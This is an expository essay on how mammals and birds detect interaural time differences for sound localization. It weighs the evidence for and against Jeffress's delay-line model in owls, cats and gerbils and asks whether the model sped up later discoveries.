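Such a neuron is hard to interpret because it is in the midbrain, where it can receive input from several MSO neurons with different preferred frequencies. Suppose two of these inputs fit Jeffress's model and have best ITDs of 208 µs and 139 µs, one eighth of a period at 600 and 900 Hz. A 600 Hz tone excites mainly the first and a 900 Hz tone mainly the second, so the midbrain neuron's best ITD will shift with frequency even though neither input's does. In 1998 McAlpine and colleagues reported signs of this convergence in guinea pig neurons that departed from the model.

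Convergence does not explain all of the evidence, because Joris and van der Heijden also cite fixed phase shifts in the MSO, which they say change a neuron's response to noise. As the ITD varies, the response has a main peak with a smaller peak on either side. A delay line adds only a time delay, which would shift the whole curve without changing its shape, so the side peaks would stay equal. In many recordings, however, one side peak is smaller than the other.

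Benichoux and colleagues' title, *Neural tuning matches frequency-dependent time differences between the ears*, suggests a purpose for this behaviour. A sound from one direction produces a larger ITD at low frequencies than at high ones. If a neuron's best ITD changed by the same amount, the neuron could represent one direction at every frequency, which a fixed delay line could not do exactly. But in Hartmann's formula, which treats the head as a smooth sphere, the low-frequency ITD is at most one and a half times the high-frequency ITD. The cat neuron's best ITD more than doubled, so the formula could account for only part of the change.

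### Retracing the cat's axons

The guinea pig findings gave anatomists a new reason to examine the cat's delay lines. If axons alone produced the typical best ITDs, neurons tuned to low frequencies would need the longest delays. At a conduction speed of 4 metres per second, a delay of one eighth of a period would require 0.5 mm of extra axon at 1,000 Hz, 1 mm at 500 Hz and 2 mm at 250 Hz.

In 2011, Karino and colleagues published a new analysis of the axons that Smith and colleagues had filled in 1993. The original description had been largely qualitative. Karino and colleagues used a computer attached to a microscope to trace 14 axons from 12 cats in three dimensions and measure the distance along each one to the ends of its branches. The tracings included nine sets of branches to the opposite MSO and seven to the MSO on the same side.

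The results for the opposite-side axons partly matched the earlier report. In six of the nine, branches became significantly longer towards the back of the MSO. On average, those axons gained 0.91 mm in length for every millimetre in that direction, close to the 1 mm expected of an ideal delay line. But no axon reached the whole length of the nucleus, and most covered between 40% and 60% of it, so a single axon could not supply the full row of detectors in Jeffress's drawing.

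The same-side axons were less consistent. Four lengthened towards the front, as Jeffress's drawing requires, but the other three lengthened towards the back, like the axons from the other side. Best ITD depends on the difference between the two delays, so when both paths lengthen in the same direction, their effects partly cancel.

Karino and colleagues then estimated the delays and compared them with best ITDs recorded in cats. The delays were too small, particularly for neurons tuned to low frequencies. Carr and MacLeod therefore write that the path lengths cannot account for the distribution of best ITDs in the cat.

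This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the marker often faded before the finest branches ended. Length is also an imperfect guide to delay, because an axon's speed depends on its thickness and the spacing of the breaks in its insulation. *Glial Cell Contributions to Auditory Brainstem Development* cites a gerbil study in which branches to the opposite MSO were thicker than those to the same side and had breaks that were farther apart. Both features normally speed up conduction, so they would reduce the extra delay on the longer path. For Jeffress's model to hold despite the evidence on length, speed would have to change systematically along the row of neurons, and a difference between the two sides does not show that it does.

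Recordings from gerbils have also weakened the case for a map. In 2015 Franken and colleagues recorded from MSO neurons and labelled them, so they knew exactly where each neuron was. According to Joris and van der Heijden, best ITDs did not form a map from front to back. This is a more direct test than Yin and Chan's combined recordings, although cats and gerbils may differ.

### Recordings from inside the detectors

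In mammals, the evidence for coincidence detection has held up much better than the evidence for delay lines. Goldberg and Brown had inferred coincidence detection from neurons' firing alone. To see how a neuron combines its inputs, physiologists have to record the small voltage changes that signals from each ear produce in it, including those too weak to make it fire.

In 2013, Van der Heijden and colleagues recorded from neurons in living gerbils by placing an electrode against each cell. The sum of the voltage changes from the two ears predicted when a neuron would fire in response to tones. A later study extended the result to sounds with many frequencies.

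Recordings from inside the neuron show the process directly. Experimenters play a tone of slightly different frequency to each ear, so the tones drift in and out of step. When the tones are in step, the inputs from the two ears combine into large voltage changes that make the neuron fire. When they are out of step, the inputs arrive separately and are usually too small to do so.

Even here, the circuit does not fully match Jeffress's model. Franken and colleagues found that the arrival times of the two ears' inputs did not fully predict the best ITD. The inputs differed slightly in their pattern over time, and the cell's electrical properties turned that difference into a shift in phase. A mammalian coincidence detector can therefore help set its own best ITD, whereas in Jeffress's model the best ITD depends entirely on when the inputs arrive.

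### Which predictions hold in mammals?

| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| MSO neurons detect coincidences | Supported | Recordings in dogs, cats and gerbils agree, though arrival times do not fully determine best ITD |
| Axonal delays increase along the row | Partly supported | Many cat axons have graded lengths, but the estimated delays are too small |
| Neurons lie in order of best ITD | Doubtful | Combined recordings from cats show a trend, but labelled neurons in gerbils do not |
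| A neuron has the same best ITD at every tone frequency | Contradicted | Many neurons have a characteristic phase that a delay line cannot produce |
| Each frequency band covers the physiological range | Contradicted in small mammals | Best ITDs depend on preferred frequency; cats fit better, and human data are missing |

Joris, who helped trace the first cat delay lines in 1993, concluded in a later review with van der Heijden that axonal delay lines producing a map of ITD no longer seem plausible in mammals. But in *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (2025), Francesco De Santis and Alberto Antonietti describe the existence of Jeffress's circuit in mammals as still debated. The uncertainty is greatest for mammals with large heads, because the strongest evidence against the model comes from gerbils and guinea pigs.

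## What do mammals use instead?

Jeffress used one mechanism to solve two problems. The brain has to create internal delays so that different neurons prefer different ITDs, and it has to work out a sound's direction from those neurons' activity. Mammals could solve the two problems separately. A brain without long delay lines could still locate a sound by which neuron is most active. In 2002 Physics Today described a model by Doug Fitzpatrick and colleagues in which inhibition made neurons sensitive to large ITDs even though the delay lines were short. A brain could also have delay lines but locate sounds by comparing only the total activity on its two sides. Evidence against Jeffress's solution to one problem is therefore weak evidence against his solution to the other.

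### Blocking inhibition in gerbils

Much of the debate about internal delays goes back to an experiment on the gerbil's MSO. In *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding*, Brand, Behrend and colleagues (2002) examined what the inhibitory inputs to MSO neurons do. These inputs have no role in Jeffress's model. They release glycine, a chemical that makes the receiving neuron less likely to fire, and their timing is very precise.

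The researchers played tones through headphones and recorded how often single neurons fired at each ITD. They then used a weak electric current to release strychnine from a fine glass pipette next to the neuron. Strychnine blocks the receptors for glycine, so it removes the inhibition but leaves the excitation. One neuron fired most when a tone near 1,000 Hz reached the opposite ear 200 µs early. Blocking the neuron's inhibition moved this peak towards zero. Physics Today reports similar shifts in the four other neurons they tested with the drug.

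If axon length alone determined the best ITD, strychnine might have changed how much the neuron fired but should not have moved the peak. Tom Yin, whose recordings from cats had supported Jeffress, said the findings "throw a monkey wrench into the Jeffress model". Five neurons is a small sample, but *Sound Source Localization Mechanisms in Gerbil Medial Superior Olive* (Plauška, 2021) reports that Pecka and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in 2008.

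The inhibitory inputs are not themselves sensitive to ITD. Brand and colleagues therefore concluded that the timing of the inhibition relative to the excitation is what matters. They supported this with a computer model of a coincidence detector that received excitation from both ears and precisely timed inhibition from the opposite ear.

### How could inhibition delay a signal?

In this account, inhibition from the opposite ear arrives just before that ear's excitation and delays its effect. The sound must then reach the opposite ear earlier for the two ears' signals to coincide. Strychnine removes the delay, so the peak moves back towards zero.

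Inhibition has to cross an extra synapse to reach the MSO, so it is not obvious that it could arrive first. Grothe's explanation is that it travels part of the way along thicker axons, which conduct faster.

Suppose that a 1,000 Hz tone makes both the excitation from the opposite ear and the inhibition rise and fall as cosines. To delay the signal by 200 µs, the inhibition would have to fluctuate at least 95% as strongly as the excitation. If it fluctuated only half as strongly and came 200 µs earlier, subtracting it would leave a cosine that peaks about 82 µs later than the excitation. This is almost the largest delay that inhibition of that strength can produce, whatever its timing.

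The inhibition would also have to be fast. At 1,000 Hz, it must build up and fade within 1,000 µs to affect one part of each cycle more than another. If it fades too slowly, each cycle's inhibition merges with the next cycle's, and the neuron receives a steady signal that cannot shift the peak.

For example, suppose inhibition would be as strong as the excitation if the signal changed very slowly, but each inhibitory input takes 1 millisecond to fade to 37% of its initial size. The table shows how much of the fluctuation would remain and the largest delay it could produce.

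| Tone (Hz) | Remaining fluctuation | Largest possible delay (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47% | 259 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 25 |

Slow inhibition could therefore produce useful delays at low frequencies but not near 1,000 Hz, where the gerbil neuron had a best ITD of 200 µs.

Some evidence on the speed of inhibition comes from the lateral superior olive (LSO), a nucleus beside the MSO that receives inhibition from the same source. Plauška notes that when a sound's loudness fluctuates more than about 300 times a second, LSO neurons no longer respond to the ITD of the fluctuations, perhaps because inhibition lasts too long. However, Beiderbeck, Myoga and colleagues recorded from the LSO in living animals for *Precisely timed inhibition facilitates action potential firing for spatial coding* (2018) and found that inhibition controlled firing with microsecond precision, even during rapid series of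 clicks. This weakens the objection that inhibition is too slow, but it does not show that inhibition delays signals in the MSO.

Another difficulty is that MSO neurons receive inhibition from both ears. If inhibition from the near ear also came just before that ear's excitation, it would delay the near ear's signal too and cancel some of the shift. Roberts, Seeman and Golding wrote in *The relative contributions of MNTB and LNTB neurons to inhibition* (2014) that little was then known about the neurons that supply this second inhibitory input.

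### Looking for the inhibition

If leading inhibition delays the signal from the opposite ear, the neuron's voltage should dip just before each excitatory input from that ear. In *Directional hearing by linear summation of binaural inputs*, van der Heijden, Lorteije and colleagues (2013) looked for this dip in their recordings from living gerbils, whose two ears received tones 4 Hz apart.

The researchers found no dips of this kind, although recordings from brain slices had shown that the method could detect inhibitory signals smaller than 1 millivolt. The two ears' inputs simply added together. In one neuron, the sum of the average responses to each tone accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the input when both ears were stimulated. The excitatory inputs also predicted fairly well which phase difference made each neuron fire most (correlation 0.84).

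The recordings also weakened another argument for inhibition, which is that a sound in both ears at an unfavourable ITD often makes an MSO neuron fire less than a sound in one ear does. A drop in chance coincidences between impulses could explain this without active suppression. When only one ear hears a tone, axons from the other ear still fire at random, and some of their impulses coincide with those from the stimulated ear. When both ears hear tones that are out of step, the axons from each side are quiet for part of every cycle, so fewer impulses coincide by chance. In one neuron, the input varied only 5% as much at its quietest point as it did in silence, as expected if hardly any excitatory impulses were arriving at that point.

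Joris and van der Heijden add that inhibitory synapses cluster on the cell body, where they should affect signals from both ears. They also say the shifts that researchers produced in brain slices are too small to explain the range of best ITDs. One of the slice studies they cite, *Glycinergic inhibition tunes coincidence detection in the auditory brainstem* (Myoga, Lehnert and colleagues, 2014), gives inhibition a more important role in its title.

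The case against leading inhibition as the main source of delay is now fairly strong, but the strychnine result still has no agreed explanation. Besides removing a timed signal, blocking inhibition for several minutes could change the neuron's electrical properties, and that change might shift the best ITD even if inhibition does not normally set it.

### Could the delay begin in the cochlea?

In small mammals, neurons tuned to lower frequencies have longer best ITDs, so a good explanation should produce delays that grow with the sound's period. A mismatch between the places on the two cochleas that supply a neuron's inputs would do this, though researchers have not found such a mismatch in birds. If an MSO neuron's input from the opposite ear comes from a place tuned to a slightly lower frequency, it will arrive late because the wave travelling along the cochlea takes longer to reach that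 place.

Suppose the wave takes one period of a place's preferred frequency to reach that place. It would then reach the 500 Hz place in one ear after 2,000 µs and the 444 Hz place in the other after about 2,250 µs, a difference of 250 µs. Doubling both frequencies would halve the difference to 125 µs. These two differences match the typical best ITDs of guinea pig neurons tuned to 500 and 1,000 Hz.

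The difficulty is that the mismatch has to be systematic. Random wiring errors would favour the near ear as often as the opposite ear, but most best ITDs favour sounds that reach the opposite ear first. Plauška tested the idea in gerbils by recording from MSO neurons while electrically stimulating the cochlea, which let him compare best ITDs with and without the cochlear delay. He also compared each neuron's best ITD with the difference in frequency between its two inputs, found no correlation, and concluded that his findings did not support the theory.

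Joris and van der Heijden are less negative. They describe the gerbil work as showing that the cochlea contributes somewhat, and cite another study in which the mismatches did favour the opposite ear. Small mismatches probably contribute to some neurons' delays, but nobody has established how much.

### Differences between axons

Axons can also delay signals without forming the graded row Jeffress drew. In gerbils, the path to the MSO from the opposite ear is about 2.1 mm longer than the path from the near one. Plauška cites an estimate that the extra length would delay the signal by 267 to 1,069 µs if impulses travelled at the same speed on both paths. Most of that range is too long for typical best ITDs in gerbils.

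The longer axons seem to make up some of this time by conducting faster, since the stretches between gaps in their insulation are 1.85 times as long. In chickens, axons with similarly longer stretches conduct 2.4 times as fast. If faster conduction in the gerbil cancelled most of the extra travel time, the remainder could be an internal delay of about the right size. For example, the longer path would add 535 µs at 4 metres per second, and cancelling three-quarters of that would leave 134 µs.

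Plauška considers axonal delay the most plausible of the three best-known theories, largely because he rules out the other two, timed inhibition and cochlear mismatch. His view is compatible with Joris and van der Heijden's rejection of delay lines that form a map, because axons could produce a delay without arranging the neurons by best ITD. But the theory must also explain why the delays are longest in neurons tuned to low frequencies, and researchers have not measured conduction speeds that would account for this.

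### Delays inside the neuron

The neuron itself could respond faster to one ear than to the other. Jercog, Svirskis and colleagues (2010), in *Asymmetric Excitatory Synaptic Dynamics Underlie Interaural Time Difference Processing*, stimulated the axons from each side in slices of gerbil brainstem. The voltage rose faster for input from the near ear, by about 500 µs on average according to Plauška. A fast rise can make the neuron fire before its potassium channels open and oppose the change. A slow rise gives those channels more time, so the neuron would respond best when sound reached the opposite ear first.

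Later recordings from living gerbils did not show this difference. One possible reason is that Jercog and colleagues used gerbils 17 to 25 days old, and the electrical properties of MSO neurons keep changing until the animals are at least 30 days old.

Another theory depends on where the neuron's axon begins. If it grows from the dendrite that receives the near ear's input, signals from that ear travel a shorter distance before triggering an impulse. But only a minority of MSO neurons have this shape. Van der Heijden and colleagues measured the time from input to impulse in 14 neurons and found an average difference of only 5 µs between the ears.

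In the 2015 recordings by Franken and colleagues, arrival times did not fully predict the best ITD. This supports a different role for the neuron, in which a small early input can leave it less able to respond to the larger input that follows. The best ITD then shifts if one ear tends to supply more of these early inputs. The researchers did not find out why the two ears' input patterns differ.

There may be no single source of delay. Joris and van der Heijden point out that an MSO neuron responds to a sound after about 4 milliseconds, so a best ITD of 200 µs is only 5% of the total travel time. Small differences in the cochlea, the axons and the neuron could add up to that much, and their contributions could vary from neuron to neuron. An experiment that removes one source would then be hard to interpret, because the others would remain.

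### Reading direction from two totals

Most MSO neurons in small mammals fire more for sounds on the opposite side, wherever the delays come from. In the two-channel code, which revives von Békésy's proposal, the brain compares the total activity of the left and right MSO.

The code relies on the slopes of the neurons' response curves. Suppose a neuron tuned to 500 Hz has a best ITD of 250 µs, and its average impulse count for a short sound varies with ITD as a cosine, with a maximum of 20. The table shows the effect of moving the sound enough to change the ITD by 50 µs.

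| Change in ITD (µs) | Average impulses before | Average impulses after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 17.1 | 18.1 | +1.0 |
| 250 to 300 | 20.0 | 19.9 | −0.1 |

The neuron responds most strongly at 250 µs, but it is about eight times as sensitive to a change near zero. Even there, its response changes by only one impulse, while the normal variation from one sound to the next would be about four if impulses occurred at random. The brain could overcome this by adding up the responses of many neurons. With 100 neurons, the change would be 102 impulses and the random variation about 41.

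Recordings from the cat's auditory cortex show a similar pattern. *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex* (Stecker, Harrington and Middlebrooks, 2005) reports that most neurons responded best to sounds far to the left or right, but their activity changed most as the source moved near the midline. From these responses, the researchers could easily tell left from right, but they were much less accurate at locating sounds within each half of space. They proposed that the brain compares opposing populations of neurons. But the cortex is several stages beyond the MSO, so it may use a different code.

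### When do two totals become ambiguous?

If each side's activity follows a cosine that peaks one eighth of a period from zero, the difference between the two totals for a pure tone is proportional to sin(2πf × ITD), where f is the tone's frequency. As the sound moves to the side, the difference grows until the ITD reaches a quarter of a period, then shrinks.

The table shows this for a 1,000 Hz tone. A positive ITD means the right ear leads, and each side's activity can vary from 0 to 100.

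| ITD (µs) | Left side | Right side | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 171 |
| 100 | 99 | 58 | 42 | 157 |
| 250 | 85 | 15 | 71 | 100 |
| 400 | 42 | 1 | 42 | 43 |
| 500 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 29 |
| 600 | 1 | 42 | −42 | 43 |

A circuit that used only the difference would confuse an ITD of 100 µs with one of 400 µs, but only because the two-channel code discards so much information. At 600 µs it would put the sound on the wrong side, and so would a place code, because the phase is identical to that of a tone with an ITD of −400 µs.

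The brain could reduce the problem by dividing the difference by the total, which would also correct for loudness. In this example, the result keeps rising up to an ITD of 375 µs. Using many frequencies would help too. According to *Cellular mechanisms for resolving phase ambiguity in the owl's inferior colliculus*, both mammals and birds can hear phantom sources when a sound contains only a narrow band of frequencies, but not when it contains a broad one.

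The ambiguity starts at lower frequencies in animals with larger heads. A gerbil's largest ITD is 130 µs, so the simple difference works for every direction up to about 1,900 Hz. The limit is about 710 Hz for a cat and about 330 Hz for a human, whose largest ITD at low frequencies is about 750 µs. Two broad channels therefore suit a gerbil much better than a human, who is most sensitive to ITD between 700 and 1,000 Hz.

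In 2004 Harper and McAlpine developed this reasoning into a theory of optimal coding by calculating which set of best ITDs would be most informative for a given head size and sound frequency. When the head's largest ITD is a small fraction of the sound's period, two groups of neurons with steep slopes near zero work well. When it is a large fraction, some directions fall near the peaks and troughs of those neurons' curves, and neurons with other best ITDs become useful. The theory may explain the unusual best ITDs in small mammals, but it doesn't imply that every mammal uses two channels.

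The argument's main weakness is that these neurons may serve purposes other than accurate localization. Joris and van der Heijden object that it considers only how well neurons detect a change in ITD, and not how well they help an animal hear a faint sound in noise, for which the peaks matter more than the slopes. A set of best ITDs that is not ideal for localization could still be a good compromise between the two tasks.

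### Using more than two totals

Adding up all the neurons on each side also makes the result depend on the sound's frequencies. For a human listener, an ITD of 200 µs corresponds to a source about 15° to the side. At that ITD, the difference between the two sides would be 37% of its maximum for a 300 Hz tone and 68% for a 600 Hz tone. A circuit calibrated for the lower tone would place the higher one at about 32°. To avoid this error, the brain would have to keep the frequencies separate or correct for the sound's spectrum.

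Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, tested several ways of estimating a sound's direction from neurons' activity. They made the task increasingly realistic by varying the sound's spectrum, adding noise and including the way sound bends around the head. They concluded that the total activity on each side of the brain does not contain enough information to estimate direction as reliably as animals do.

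Their alternative uses the differences between neurons. Neurons on the same side vary in their best ITDs and preferred frequencies, and adding their responses together discards that variation. A circuit that responds to the pattern across the population can use the variation to distinguish a change in direction from a change in spectrum. The Hearing Review's *Mass Eye and Ear Researchers Turn Current Sound Localization Theories* (2013) emphasizes that this approach can also explain how an animal could locate sounds using only one half of its brain. A code that depends on comparing the two halves does not easily allow this.

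The simulations are good evidence against the simplest two-channel code, but they do not show what the brain does. A circuit that can use the whole population needs the right connections, which the brain has to acquire through development or learning. Intermediate codes are also possible. For instance, the brain could calculate a left-right difference for each frequency band and then combine the results, which would avoid the spectral error in the example above.

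### What do human listeners hear?

Researchers have not measured best ITDs in the human MSO, so the human evidence about these codes is indirect. One test is whether loudness affects where a sound seems to come from. With a place code, a quiet sound should seem to come from the same place as a loud one, but with a code that uses the difference between two totals, it should seem closer to the middle.

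Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019) tested this in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*. They found that listeners hear quieter sounds closer to the midline, which favours a code that depends on how much the neurons fire.

The result does not rule out a place code, though. Quiet sounds produce less reliable signals, so a listener might rely more on an expectation that sounds come from ahead. That would also make quiet sounds seem closer to the middle, whichever code the brain used for its original estimate.

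Joris and van der Heijden explain that when a low-frequency tone is loud enough, some of the cells that send input to the MSO fire once per cycle. Making the tone louder then has little effect on how often they fire. A two-channel code could therefore produce large errors for very quiet sounds but only small ones at ordinary levels.

People's ability to hear sounds in noise seems to depend on long internal delays, which suggested that the human brain has a wide range of them. But *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* presents a model that can explain this ability with only two channels, so good performance on this task does not establish that people have a Jeffress array.

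### A second timing circuit

Mammals may use the LSO as well as the MSO to measure ITDs. Textbooks describe the LSO as the nucleus that compares sound levels. The near ear excites its neurons and the opposite ear inhibits them, which lets them compare levels but can also let them compare arrival times. A neuron can fire if a click reaches the near ear first, because excitation arrives before inhibition. If the click reaches the opposite ear first, inhibition can arrive in time to stop the neuron from firing.

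Franken, Bondy and colleagues (2021), in *Glycinergic axonal inhibition subserves acute spatial sensitivity to sudden increases*, found that LSO neurons in gerbils are extremely sensitive to the ITD of sudden sounds. Joris and van der Heijden report that MSO neurons lack this steep sensitivity to clicks. They suggest that the LSO's sensitivity helps animals locate the rustling of other animals moving.

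Earlier researchers may have missed this because their electrodes picked up the wrong cells. Recordings that also labelled the cells showed that the most common type of LSO neuron does not respond in the way physiologists had long considered typical of the nucleus. Some mammals therefore have a timing circuit for sudden sounds that depends on inhibition and does not require a row of delay lines. This circuit does not explain how they locate continuous low-frequency sounds, for which the MSO remains the better candidate.

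### Why would birds and mammals differ?

Grothe and Pecka trace the difference between birds and mammals to their eardrums, which evolved separately, although both groups inherited the hair cells that turn sound into nerve impulses. They call two structures homologous only if they share a developmental origin and did the same job in the last common ancestor. By this definition, the nucleus laminaris and the MSO are only analogous.

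This history could also explain why inhibition matters more in mammals. Early mammals probably relied on level differences, which the LSO measures by balancing excitation against inhibition. The brainstem nucleus that brings inhibition from the opposite ear to the LSO also inhibits the MSO. If mammals began using low-frequency ITDs only later, they may have adapted a circuit that already contained fast inhibition.

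A different explanation is that each animal uses the code that suits its hearing. Barn owls compare timing at frequencies as high as 7 kHz, where a quarter of a period is only 36 µs, so the difference between two broad channels would be ambiguous for many of the directions an owl needs to distinguish. A gerbil using ITDs below 1,900 Hz does not have this problem.

Birds that hear mainly low frequencies should still have delay lines if ancestry matters most, but should resemble gerbils if frequency does. Chickens do have axonal delay lines, and Leibold and Grothe report that delay lines and a map of space seem to exist more widely among birds and reptiles. This favours ancestry as the explanation for the wiring. But chickens' best ITDs at low frequencies often lie outside the range their heads can produce, as they do in small mammals, so ancestry does not fully explain how the circuit is tuned.

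Optimal coding predicts that a large mammal with good low-frequency hearing should have more evenly spread best ITDs than a gerbil, at frequencies where the large mammal's maximum ITD is a substantial part of the sound's period. Cats show some sign of this, but recordings from an animal with a head as large as a human's would be a stronger test.

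## Did having the model in advance speed up the discoveries?

Jeffress's model probably helped researchers interpret the owl's timing circuit, and it may have saved them a few years, but there is little evidence that it saved decades. In research on mammals, it prompted some experiments and may have delayed others. The dates of the discoveries are not enough to settle the question, because the model was already available when they were made.

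### What the dates show

| Year | Event | Years after Jeffress's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Von Békésy proposes a comparison of two neural populations | – |
| 1948 | Jeffress publishes his model | 0 |
| 1958 | Payne and Drury show that a barn owl can catch a mouse by hearing alone | 10 |
| 1966 | Physiologists first record single neurons sensitive to ITD, in the midbrain | 18 |
| 1978 | Knudsen and Konishi report the owl's map of auditory space | 30 |
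| 1981 | Earphone experiments show that owls turn their heads according to ITD | 33 |
| 1983 | Young and Rubel trace axons to the chick's nucleus laminaris | 35 |
| 1986 | Sullivan and Konishi report a map of time differences in the owl's nucleus laminaris | 38 |
| 1988 | Carr and Konishi describe the owl's delay lines | 40 |
| 1993 | Smith and colleagues describe possible delay lines in the cat | 45 |
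| 2001 | McAlpine and colleagues publish the guinea pig recordings | 53 |
| 2002 | Brand and colleagues block inhibition in the gerbil's MSO | 54 |

Researchers found the owl's delay lines 40 years after Jeffress's paper. Other starting points for the count are just as reasonable and give much shorter intervals.

| Starting point | Years to the 1988 delay lines | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
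| Jeffress's paper, 1948 | 40 | From hypothesis to evidence |
| Payne and Drury's owl, 1958 | 30 | From behaviour to circuit |
| The owl's map of space, 1978 | 10 | From the map to the mechanism behind it |
| Separate pathways for time and level, 1984 | 4 | From knowing where to look to finding the delays |

When the search ended is also debatable. A report of unequal axons in the chick came out in 1983, and Carr and Konishi published their full account of the owl in 1990. Someone who required a causal test of the delays would say the search has not ended.

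For mammals, the guinea pig results came 53 years after Jeffress's paper but 35 years after the first recordings of ITD-sensitive neurons. Those results were evidence against the model, so this interval isn't directly comparable to the owl's.

None of the intervals in the table measures how much time the model saved. They would still be 40, 30, 10 and 4 years if it had saved none. To calculate the saving, we would need to know when researchers would have found the owl's delay lines without the model, but that date is unknown. A saving's share of the total time also depends on the starting date. Suppose the model saved five years, so that researchers would otherwise have found the delay lines in 1993. Those five years would be 11% of the time from 1948 to 1993, 33% of the time from 1978 and 56% of the time from 1984.

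The 40-year interval after 1948 doesn't show that the model was useless, either. Nobody recorded from an individual ITD-sensitive neuron for the first 18 years, and for most of the interval nobody was looking for a timing circuit in the owl.

### How could the model have helped?

Most obviously, the model helped researchers decide what to measure. An anatomist without a hypothesis could have accurately described the interleaved axons in the owl's nucleus laminaris without knowing what they were for. Carr and Konishi also measured when impulses arrived at each depth, which they would have had little reason to do without some idea of delay lines.

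The titles of the cat studies also show the model's influence. The subtitle of the 1993 paper by Smith and colleagues includes "evidence for delay lines", and that of the 1999 paper by Beckius and colleagues includes "observations related to delay lines". Both groups used Jeffress's concept to interpret what they saw. Karino and colleagues later estimated that the cat's delays were too small. The concept helped anatomists recognize a delay line in the owl, but it may have made them too ready to see one in the cat.

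Researchers would have had the idea of coincidence detection without Jeffress. Joris and van der Heijden cite it in other early models, including one by McCulloch and Pitts in 1943 and one by Licklider in 1951. They credit Jeffress with first proposing a range of internal delays, which is therefore his more distinctive contribution. Even so, once Sullivan and Konishi had found a map of time differences in 1986, something had to produce those differences, and unequal axons were an obvious candidate because Young and Rubel had already traced some in the chick.

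If the owl papers first cited Jeffress to justify a planned experiment, that would suggest his model guided the search, but if they cited him only when interpreting results, that would suggest the model explained something researchers would have found anyway. Wagner and colleagues compare the finished circuit with Jeffress's model but do not say when Konishi's laboratory took the model up. Konishi had moved in 1975 to Caltech, where Jeffress had once been a visiting professor, but that is not evidence of influence.

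The early owl research does not look like an attempt to test Jeffress's model. In 1973, when the model was 25 years old, Konishi was testing Payne's theory about loudness and concluded that the owl did not seem to use phase. His laboratory became more interested in timing after the earphone experiments. If the model sped up the work on the owl, it probably did so in the 1980s.

### What else set the pace?

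The choice of animal was probably at least as important as the model. The Danish physiologist August Krogh argued that many biological problems are most conveniently studied in a particular species, an idea biologists call the Krogh principle. The barn owl is a good example. Its auditory nuclei are larger and more regularly arranged than those of a pigeon or chicken, which, according to Wagner and colleagues, makes them easier to study.

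The owl's hearing also suited this question. McAlpine and Grothe (2003), in *Sound localization and delay lines*, explain that a neuron that compares the timing of two signals is more sharply tuned to ITD when it responds to higher frequencies. Owl neurons respond to higher frequencies than gerbil neurons, so their response peaks are much narrower, and a small change in best ITD from one neuron to the next is easier to detect. Researchers who began with gerbils would have found a map harder to detect, even if gerbils had one.

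*A perspective on neuroethology* reports that many researchers in the field advise students to find the "champion" species for the behaviour they want to study. It gives the example of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Researchers looked for them in quails without success, then found them in the tufted titmouse, a bird that stores food and has an exceptional memory for places.

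Laboratories now often choose animals for different reasons. Wagner and colleagues say that a "model system" once meant a species with a useful adaptation, but now usually means one that is cheap, breeds quickly and is easy to alter genetically. A laboratory using those criteria would probably choose mice or rats over barn owls, but Joris and van der Heijden say that these rodents lack low-frequency hearing and so are poor subjects for studying the circuit Jeffress had in mind. Wagner and colleagues have spent their careers on specialist animals and argue for more support for such work, but the owl's history is good evidence for their view.

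Konishi began his owl research with three nestlings from a local birdwatcher, after Payne had shown how well barn owls hunt by ear. He did not choose the species for its fit with Jeffress's model. McAlpine and Grothe likewise say the owl research started in ethology, the study of natural behaviour, and only later became the standard example of sound localization.

New methods were also necessary. The earphone experiments had shown that timing mattered, but anatomists still had to trace single axons to find out where the delays might come from. The model dated from 1948, but nobody tested its wiring this way until anatomists published tracings for the chick in 1983, followed by the owl in 1990 and the cat in 1993. A newly practical method explains three such studies in ten years more easily than a theory that had already been available for 35 years. But the method may have been productive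 partly because anatomists knew from the theory what to look for.

The order of the owl research could also explain its speed. Konishi's group began with a map in the midbrain and traced its inputs backwards, and by 1984 this search pointed to nucleus laminaris. The group would have reached that nucleus without knowing about Jeffress's model, which at most could have helped them decide what to do next.

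Researchers studying mammals had the same model for the same length of time, but they still do not agree on where the internal delays come from. The model alone was therefore not enough to produce a quick answer. The comparison with owls is imperfect because the circuit in mammals seems to differ from the one Jeffress drew, and a correct hypothesis should help more than an incorrect one. The MSO is also hard to record from, and Physics Today compares recording a single neuron there to picking out one voice in a choir singing in unison.

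### Konishi's remark about the gold

Konishi's remark that "The gold is off the owl" might seem to show that he did not expect much from Jeffress's model. Wagner and Carr heard it between 1984 and 1988, when his laboratory had the map of auditory space but not yet a full account of the computation behind it. It would have been odd for him to say then that the best was over if he had regarded delay lines as the next great discovery.

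The remark can be read in other ways. Konishi may have expected to find Jeffress's circuit and thought that confirming someone else's prediction would be less exciting than discovering an unexpected map, in which case the remark would be evidence that the model was influential. He might also have been advising two young researchers to find an animal and a subject of their own, or just provoking them.

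His actions suggest that he did not mean it literally. He published the map of time differences with Sullivan in 1986 and the delay lines with Carr in 1988, so his laboratory was still investigating the owl's timing circuit in the period the remark comes from. The recollection covers four years and does not date the remark, so it is unclear whether he made it before or after the 1986 result.

The remark was also recalled from memory and published more than 35 years later, in an article that uses it to argue that there is still much to learn from owls. Carr is one of the two people who remember it, and she made some of the later discoveries herself. The story is good evidence that an expert can underestimate what remains to be discovered in his own field, but it provides very little evidence about whether a theory helped to make those discoveries.

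### Did the model slow work on mammals?

Critics who argue that the model delayed research can point first to how widely it was accepted. In 2003, McAlpine and Grothe called it dominant enough to count as the field's paradigm, which they attributed partly to its elegance and partly to the success of the owl research. In 2005, the PLoS Biology summary *How the Brain Signals a Sound Source* still called it the "long-standing model", while also describing evidence from the mammalian cortex that did not fit it. To show that the model's popularity caused a delay, critics also need to identify experiments that physiologists could have done sooner and explain why they didn't.

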